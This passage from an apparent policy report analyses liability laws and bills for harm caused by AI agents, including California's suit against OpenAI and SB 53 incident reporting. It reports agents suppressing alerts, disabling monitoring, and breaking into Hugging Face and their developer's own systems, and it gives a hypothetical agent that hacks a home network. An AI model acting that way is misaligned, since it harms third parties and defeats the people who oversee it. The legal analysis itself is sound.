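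The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The total would be about $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents, and $5 billion if it counted a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled. Only the last would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. An order to test its models differently could cost OpenAI more than either of the smaller sums, because it would slow development.

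The case also shows how disclosure can hurt a developer. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the attorney general's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but only 27 publicly. The attorney general says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with material already public. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Ramakrishnan's argument predicts this reticence, though a company might also withhold details to protect its security or reputation.

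#### What the developers changed

In its August report, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It later told the Associated Press that it had also published technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Anthropic announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

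Anthropic made that change ten days after LASST sued OpenAI, so it may have wanted to avoid becoming the next defendant. But both developers had other strong reasons to act. The incidents embarrassed them, worried their customers, drew the attention of regulators in the United States and Europe, and prompted legislators to draft bills. OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, including one that stored its passwords, so better containment protected the company as well as outsiders.

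### A suit to stop frontier development

The four nonprofits that sued on 12 November want much more than better test environments. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that five developers are building systems they can't control and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the plaintiffs' lawyers include LASST's founder.

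In the economic model, this suit is about the activity level. Damages would let a developer continue if the benefits exceeded the expected harm, whereas the order these plaintiffs want would stop the work however much the developer was willing to pay. Such an order has an advantage for catastrophes, because no company could pay for one afterwards. The complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite such a loss. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous frontier AI is and what the public would lose without it. There is no agreed estimate of either, and a judge would have less technical knowledge than a regulator.

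The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants' own statements. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". If such statements help to win an injunction, executives will have a reason to stop making them. The public would then hear less about the risk from the people who know most about it, without the risk being any lower.

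Google is a defendant because it develops models, not because it rents out processors. The plaintiffs did not sue Amazon or Microsoft, although both supply computing power to leading developers. An order against the five defendants would not stop Amazon or Microsoft from renting the same capacity to someone else.

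## Liability statutes and bills

Most plaintiffs suing over AI have had to rely on laws that predate AI agents, but legislators are now writing new ones. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and California has abolished one defence. The main proposals in Congress are still bills or drafts.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. If a developer substantially modifies an older model after that date, the modified version probably counts as a new product.

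Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The recitals mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was, but the victim has to show that the product lacked the safety that people could expect or that the law required. A developer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

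Several rules make the victim's case easier to prove:

- A victim with a plausible claim can get a court order for relevant evidence that the developer holds. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
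- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. The rule on complexity could weaken the incentive not to test by raising victims' chances of winning. In the earlier example, the developer ran the $100,000 test once those chances passed one half. The evidence rule alone wouldn't change the decision of a developer that never ran a test, because it has no results to hand over.

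A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing by keeping its own staff ignorant. However, the defence also protects developers from liability for kinds of failure that no researcher has yet described, and one of the main arguments for strict liability was that it would make developers look for such failures. Member states may remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

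The directive's biggest gap is that only people can claim, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The hotel would get nothing under the directive for its corrupted database or its lost week of business, though it might still have a claim under national negligence law. If 70% of the $100 million of damage in the four-option example fell on businesses, the developer would be liable under the directive for only $30 million. At that level of liability, it would choose plan A and spend nothing on safety.

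A cloud provider's liability depends on what it sells. A provider that imports an American developer's model into the EU could be liable as if it were the manufacturer. One that distributes a model is usually liable only if it fails to identify a manufacturer, or another responsible company in the EU, within a month of the victim's request. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, if they are under the manufacturer's control. Rented processors might fit that description, but the provider would be liable only if its own service were defective, and processors that run a dangerous agent exactly as instructed probably aren't defective.

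Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to a victim. Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays, so an indemnity like Amazon's could transfer the loss to a customer.

#### National law and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. Directives bind only governments, so if a state misses the deadline, victims there can't enforce it directly against a developer. They would have to rely on older national law or claim compensation from the state for the delay.

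In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses like the hotel lost the most, since they can't use the Product Liability Directive and must now prove fault and causation under 27 different national laws.

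### California's AB 316

AB 316, the California law that the nonprofit LASST cited against OpenAI, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new claim and doesn't change the standard of care. Defendants can still argue that they were careful, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more to blame.

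AB 316 has a small but useful effect on incentives. Without it, a developer might have hoped to pay less in damages if its agent acted with little human control, which would have given it a reason to remove controls. The law doesn't mention cloud providers. A provider that runs a model for its customers may count as a user of AI, while one that only rents out processors probably doesn't. The law also doesn't restrict contracts, so a developer can still ask its customers to cover its losses.

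### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't specify what would happen to companies that don't.

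This policy relies on existing law being strong enough, and several legal experts doubt that it is. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. Weil warned that no one might be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In an earlier statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that existing law would not deter malicious and criminal misuse enough, and that courts might respond slowly because they can decide only the cases before them.

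Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says he wouldn't bring charges over these incidents under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks repeated incidents may change that, because only the first developer whose agents broke out could claim not to know they were capable of it. Each incident a developer disclosed would strengthen his argument, which gives developers another reason to disclose less. Even so, a developer could know that a model can hack without knowing that it will break into a particular computer.

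Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about civil claims. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he argued that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with new situations and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers over unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also wanted Congress to do more. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports proposals to let consumers sue over cyberattacks by AI agents and to make developers and deployers strictly liable when such attacks kill or seriously injure someone.

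### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired that hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the hacking law to companies whose AI agents break into other people's systems. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill has been introduced, while LaCasse reports only plans to introduce it.

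*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

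The words "should have known" in this bill would remove the advantage that a knowledge requirement can give a developer with no monitoring, because a developer that never tested its model's hacking ability couldn't use its ignorance as a defense. Since every leading developer now knows that its agents can hack, most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. This negligence test would have little effect on how many agents a careful developer released.

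The threat of prison applies to managers even if their company couldn't pay damages. It might make them too cautious, though, because nobody has yet established which limits on an AI agent's hacking ability are reasonable. Some limits would also make the agent worse at finding flaws in its owner's systems.

The existing hacking law counts revenue lost when service is interrupted as a loss and lets some victims sue. If the bill keeps those provisions, it would help the hotel more than ordinary negligence law, which might not cover a week of lost business. A cloud provider that only rents out processors is neither the developer nor, in any ordinary sense, the operator of its customer's agent, so it would probably have no new reason to act on the hotel's complaint.

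### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would go further, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of the discussion draft on 7 October 2026. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

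The difference between the two proposals matters most when a developer has taken every precaution a court would expect and its agent still breaks in. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act the hotel would probably lose, and under the CLAIM Act the developer would pay. The CLAIM Act would give developers a reason to look for precautions that courts can't see, or to delay a release that remained risky. It wouldn't help against a developer that couldn't pay. Trahan's proposal is aimed at developers, so it would presumably affect cloud providers only if they had developed the agent themselves or if developers passed on costs.

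### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, is the most detailed federal proposal. It would treat AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue. Durbin predicted that this would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The bill's text shows which precautions developers would have reason to take, though a sponsor's prediction isn't evidence that they would take them.

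A victim could win against a developer in any of four ways:

1. The developer was careless in designing the system. The victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
2. The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
3. The system didn't live up to an express promise.
4. The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer distributed it. In that case the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

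The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that the list contains no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The bill also doesn't explain how a "defective condition" differs from a careless design. If courts treated a bad design as a defective condition, victims could use the strict rule and wouldn't have to prove that a better design existed. Otherwise, the strict rule might cover very little.

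Design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", as well as the choice of training data and testing. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if that kind of harm normally results from a defect and nothing else was the sole cause. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

Deployers would face much less liability. They would count as developers only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss them from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. A travel agency that let its agent cancel thousands of bookings without approval might owe nothing under the bill, although state negligence law could still apply. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that limiting deployers' liability in this way is a mistake while AI systems still need careful checking.

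If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer would have to pay in its place. This would give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay and have a presence in the United States. It could matter to the many American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Foreign developers would also have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

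The bill covers financial losses, which should help the hotel. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its enforcement section gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The hotel company might therefore have to persuade its state's attorney general to act.

The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. This could include the usual cap of 12 months' fees, at least when a deployer's losses are ten times the cap. The bill doesn't mention cloud providers, but one that resells a model might be a deployer, because that term includes anyone who operates an AI system for others to use. A provider that only rents out processors would probably be neither a developer nor a deployer, and could keep both its liability cap and its customers' promise to indemnify it.

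In March 2026 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn proposed very similar rules in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Cloud providers that host other people's content could then face more legal claims, but mainly over what that content communicates.

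### A federal duty of care that overrides state law

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that could strengthen or weaken liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by 14 September.

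The bill's effect on incentives depends on whether victims could sue a developer for breaching the duty or only the government could enforce it, and on how much state law the bill would override. Stan's report leaves both questions open. If Congress overrode state tort claims and gave victims nothing in their place, developers would have a new legal duty but less to fear from lawsuits. For catastrophes, the power to block a release might still be more useful than the threat of lawsuits, since it would work before anyone was hurt and wouldn't depend on whether the developer could pay.

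A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably leave general negligence law in place, because that law doesn't target AI, but block a state law that made only frontier developers strictly liable. Blackburn's draft avoids much of this uncertainty by expressly preserving the common law, the judge-made law from which most tort law comes.

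Ball (2025) takes a similar approach in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would pause the patchwork of precautionary rules for three years and reinforce the common law as a way of holding developers accountable. This is somewhat at odds with his criticism of tort, though he may simply prefer lawsuits to early regulation.

The administration's position raises the same issue because most of the liability law it wants to rely on is state law. A broad federal override could remove the lawsuits that are supposed to keep developers careful.

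### Immunity when professionals use AI

The RISE Act, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would directly reduce developers' liability. A developer that met transparency conditions would be immune from civil claims over errors that professionals such as doctors or lawyers made while using its AI in their work. The bill would override state claims against an immune developer, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work. NBC News reports that the immunity also wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and that the bill wouldn't affect self-driving cars.

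Lummis argues that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. This is close to the rule in De Chiara and colleagues' model that makes only the doctor liable. Under that rule, the developer invests in accuracy only if doctors can see how accurate the system is. The bill's transparency conditions could therefore be valuable if the published information helps doctors compare products. If the model is right, immunity would also suit an unreliable system better than a good one.

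A patient harmed by the error could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. The immunity would protect only developers, so a cloud provider that resold a medical model would need to show that it qualified as a developer.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a July 2026 model bill for American states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over a year, so $100,000 of property damage at each of 11,000 hotels would exceed the threshold.

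A company would count as a frontier developer only if it had used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, although each state could choose its own figure. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be covered. A company that openly released a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years, including one involving a modified version. The five-year limit weakens the company's incentive to consider what people might do with the weights later, when it can no longer withdraw them.

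Under the bill, developers couldn't make customers reimburse them, and if several developers contributed to the same model, each would be liable for the whole loss. The bill doesn't require insurance, so it doesn't solve the problem that even the richest developer couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

The bill would expressly exempt cloud and other computing providers unless they are under common control with the developer or they direct or materially shape a model's design, training, evaluation or release. Google, for example, couldn't use the exemption for its own models, but it could for an independent customer's. A provider that insisted on safety tests might lose the exemption. It probably still wouldn't be liable, because the bill makes only frontier developers liable, but even a small doubt is a reason to stay out of a customer's safety work. The ruling in *Bestfoods* had a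 similar effect on parent companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such threshold for harm. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, while leaving most of the state's product liability law in place. When deciding whether a model was defective, courts would have to consider how well people could control it, what security and monitoring the developer had, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. These factors correspond closely to the safety practices that liability is supposed to encourage.

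Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years. A court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. This counters the incentive not to test more strongly than the EU's evidence rule does, because the developer must create the records as well as hand over those it has.

This bill also covers cloud providers, because anyone who makes a frontier model available to others in the course of business, including by hosting it, would be a distributor. If a defective model caused harm, the distributor would be liable alongside the developer to the extent that the distributor's own acts or omissions were a proximate (legally close enough) cause. A provider that resold the model would clearly be a distributor, but it is less clear whether renting processors to a customer who installs the model counts as hosting it.

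The ban on indemnities only protects other companies from having to reimburse a frontier developer. A cloud provider that trained no frontier models could still make its customers cover its losses, which would weaken the new incentive whenever those customers were rich.

### How the laws and bills compare

A dash means that published accounts of the proposal don't settle the point.

| Law or bill | Status | Who pays | Harm covered | Standard and main defence | Cloud providers | Can contracts shift the cost? |
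|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, importers and some others | Injury, private property and private data | Strict liability for defects; undiscoverable defect | Some resellers; chip rental only if itself defective | Between companies, but not against victims |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Whoever existing law makes liable | Whatever existing law covers | Unchanged; removes the autonomy defence | Not mentioned | Yes |
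| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced 1 October 2026 | Developers and operators | Hacking | Developer: reasonable precautions; operator: knowledge | Probably not for chip rental | — |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm from AI agents | Liable despite reasonable care | — | — |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Developers, sometimes deployers | Injury, property, financial and emotional harm | Negligence, warranty and strict liability for defects | Resellers perhaps | Unreasonable limits are unenforceable |
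| Senate duty-of-care draft | In negotiation; no text by 14 September 2026 | Leading developers | Catastrophic risks | Duty of care in design | — | — |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Professionals instead of developers | Errors in professional services | Immunity, with exceptions such as fraud and recklessness | Only if they qualify as developers | — |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Published July 2026 | Frontier developers | Mass casualties, infrastructure or over $1 billion of property damage | Strict liability; compliance is no defence | Exempt if unaffiliated | Developers can't demand indemnity |
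| Model bill on product liability | Published July 2026 | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from defective frontier models | State product law; substantial alteration | Resellers and hosts | Developers can't demand indemnity |

### An open-weight agent in a rented cloud

Suppose a developer gives away a frontier model's weights. A travel agency trains the model a little further on its bookings, builds an agent with it and runs the agent on processors rented from a cloud provider. The agent breaks into a stranger's home network to disguise where its requests come from. It deletes her family photographs and turns off the heating while she is away. The pipes burst, causing $60,000 of damage. By the time she sues, the agency is bankrupt, but the developer and the cloud provider can both pay.

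Under the EU directive, the agency is a manufacturer because it built the agent for its own use. Since it can't pay, the victim needs to show that the model was a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers might still be acting commercially, but courts would have to decide. If the developer is exempt, nobody solvent is left to sue under the directive, because the cloud provider's processors worked as intended. Member states may set up funds for such victims but don't have to.

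**In California**, she has to prove that the developer was negligent or that the model was a defective product. AB 316 stops the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, though the developer can still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. If she proves that the developer was partly at fault, it owes her the full $60,000, because the state still applies joint and several liability to economic losses. The cloud provider probably owes nothing unless she shows that it had a duty to protect her, which would be difficult even if it had ignored her complaint.

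**Under the AI LEAD Act**, the developer would pay if the model was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however carefully the developer had built it. The agency's training of the model wouldn't excuse the developer unless it had changed the model's purpose or use in a way the developer hadn't authorised or anticipated, and that change alone had caused the damage. If American courts had no jurisdiction over the developer, the agency would be liable in its place, and she would recover little or nothing. The bill probably wouldn't cover the cloud provider.

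**Under the model bill on product liability**, the developer would have to prove that the agency had substantially altered the model, and ordinary further training wouldn't count as substantial alteration. A developer that releases weights openly can't log what every copy does, so missing records might also count against it. This would offset some of the advantage a developer gets from open release when victims struggle to prove causation. The cloud provider could also owe the full $60,000 if hosting includes renting out processors and the provider's conduct was a proximate cause of the damage. The case would be clearest if she had reported the break-in and the provider had left the agent running.

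The result changes if the victim is the hotel and its only loss is a week of trade. The EU directive excludes claims by companies. California negligence law covers purely financial losses only in limited circumstances. The AI LEAD Act covers financial harm but may not let a company sue. The model bill leaves most of state product law in place, and that law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

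## Duties to audit, report incidents and check customers

The woman with the burst pipes has a claim only if she can show whose agent broke into her network. Under most liability rules, whether she can show this depends on what records the companies happened to keep. Accountability duties can require companies to keep those records before any harm occurs.

### How a duty changes a lawsuit

A duty also gives a court a standard to measure a company against. Fathom, an advocacy group that wants independent bodies to verify AI systems, describes in its newsletter, fathomai, how hard it is to judge a company without one. A juror might have to decide whether a developer chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. By then the technology would have changed so much that other developers would learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

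In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if legislators meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. In others, the jury weighs the breach as evidence of negligence. Either way, the victim must show that the breach caused the harm. When an AI agent breaks into a hotel's reservation system, the hotel has a good argument for causation if the developer skipped a required test that would have revealed the agent's tendency to do this. The argument is poor if the developer ran the test but reported the break-in two weeks late, because the damage was done before the report was due.

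Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, proposes that courts presume a developer liable if its AI agent departed from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or from the industry's best practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had met the standards or, where none existed, that it had used reasonable safeguards. Haykel also expects disclosure to help courts, because a judge who knows what several developers do can tell when one does much less.

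Complying with a legal duty helps a company's defence less than breaching that duty hurts it. If the law required plan B in the four-option example, a court could still find that a reasonable developer would have chosen plan C, unless a safe harbour protected the developer.

Duties can also influence companies that damages don't deter. The developer with only $30 million chose plan A because it couldn't pay for most of the harm it might cause. Under negligence, plan C would cost it $500,000 more on average, so it would switch if it expected to pay more than that in fines for ignoring the standard. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the regulator would have to catch more than half of the offenders. But the company could afford the fine, and the regulator could impose it before anyone was hurt.

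### California's SB 53 and similar laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law of this kind for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets developers design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose the evidence, which the state can check.

Large developers have five main duties, according to Brookings and the law firm O’Melveny:

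- Publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- Publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, covering its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.
- Send the same office assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.
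- Give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut this maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At its recent rate, Alphabet earns $1 million in operating income in under four minutes. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter disclosure duties and are exempt from the fines. The law is therefore weakest for the companies least able to pay damages.

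A developer can also breach SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. That makes published promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute recently warned that many frontier developers are quietly walking back safety commitments. Competition may explain this trend better than SB 53 does, but the law doesn't stop it, because developers write their own frameworks.

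There is some evidence that thresholds set in advance can change what a developer does. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were ready. But OpenAI was then under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have paused even without any legal duty.

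New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, the first serious test of SB 53. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

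The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably met the condition about testing. Arnold and Llerena find the condition about risk the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model was being deceptive without an investigation, which the report is supposed to make possible.

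State officials agreed that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The chair of the committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's agents didn't trigger the law either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

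SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits of leading developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but the investigation that did take place shows why mandatory audits could matter. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, both of which a court would want to know when deciding whether OpenAI was careless.

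Even when a developer must report an incident, the report might do little to help a victim. Arnold and Llerena write that reports need contain little more than a date and a short summary, and CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain them through records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly account of incidents, but it must leave out trade secrets. Confidentiality makes developers less afraid to report, but the hotel may never learn that a report exists. If the hotel sues, it can ask the court to order the developer to hand over its records.

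Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed. To keep the burden down, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later, and regulators could let companies submit some reports anonymously. A duty to report the results of risk assessments would also need minimum standards for the assessments. Otherwise it would add to the incentive not to investigate, because a developer could avoid reporting by assessing less.

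More has happened through investigations than through the reporting system. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Other state attorneys general have jointly demanded answers. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But California's eventual suit against OpenAI relies mainly on older unfair competition and public nuisance law, so it will provide little evidence about whether SB 53's own fines work.

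### European fines and an American accord

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show that it doesn't. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

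The victims receive none of that money, but a breach might help some of them in court. The woman with the burst pipes could benefit from the Product Liability Directive's presumption about broken safety rules, but the hotel could not.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed break-ins by their agents, and the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, The Next Web reported that month. If they are right, developers would have fewer duties during testing, when their safeguards may be weakest. OpenAI, for example, had turned off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

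The American federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before a common standard exists, so the first audits may be hard to compare.

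The accord could still affect lawsuits. A jury might see its standards as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it could face a claim for deception. Google is the only one of the three largest cloud providers on the list, which doesn't include Amazon or Microsoft. Reuters describes commitments about a company's own safety controls and doesn't mention checks on its customers.

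### What a cloud provider can know about its customers

Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers their own duties as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compare these duties to those of banks, which must identify customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some away. Their assessment of the data providers hold suggests which of these duties are realistic.

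| Data | Examples | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Who is renting the chips | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Yes, but the work would probably slow down |
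| Data on each machine | How busy the processors and memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code and data | The model, its training data, its tests | Which model it is and whether the customer tested it | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. From the billing records, the provider can work out that the customer did at most 1.7 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ for a frontier model. If data from the machines show that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the true total was about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The provider can do both calculations without reading any of the customer's files.

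Telling training from other work is less certain. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even 95% might not be enough. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large customers were secretly training frontier models, software that was wrong 5% of the time would flag about 59 customers, about 50 of them innocent. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations automatically and following up doubtful cases.

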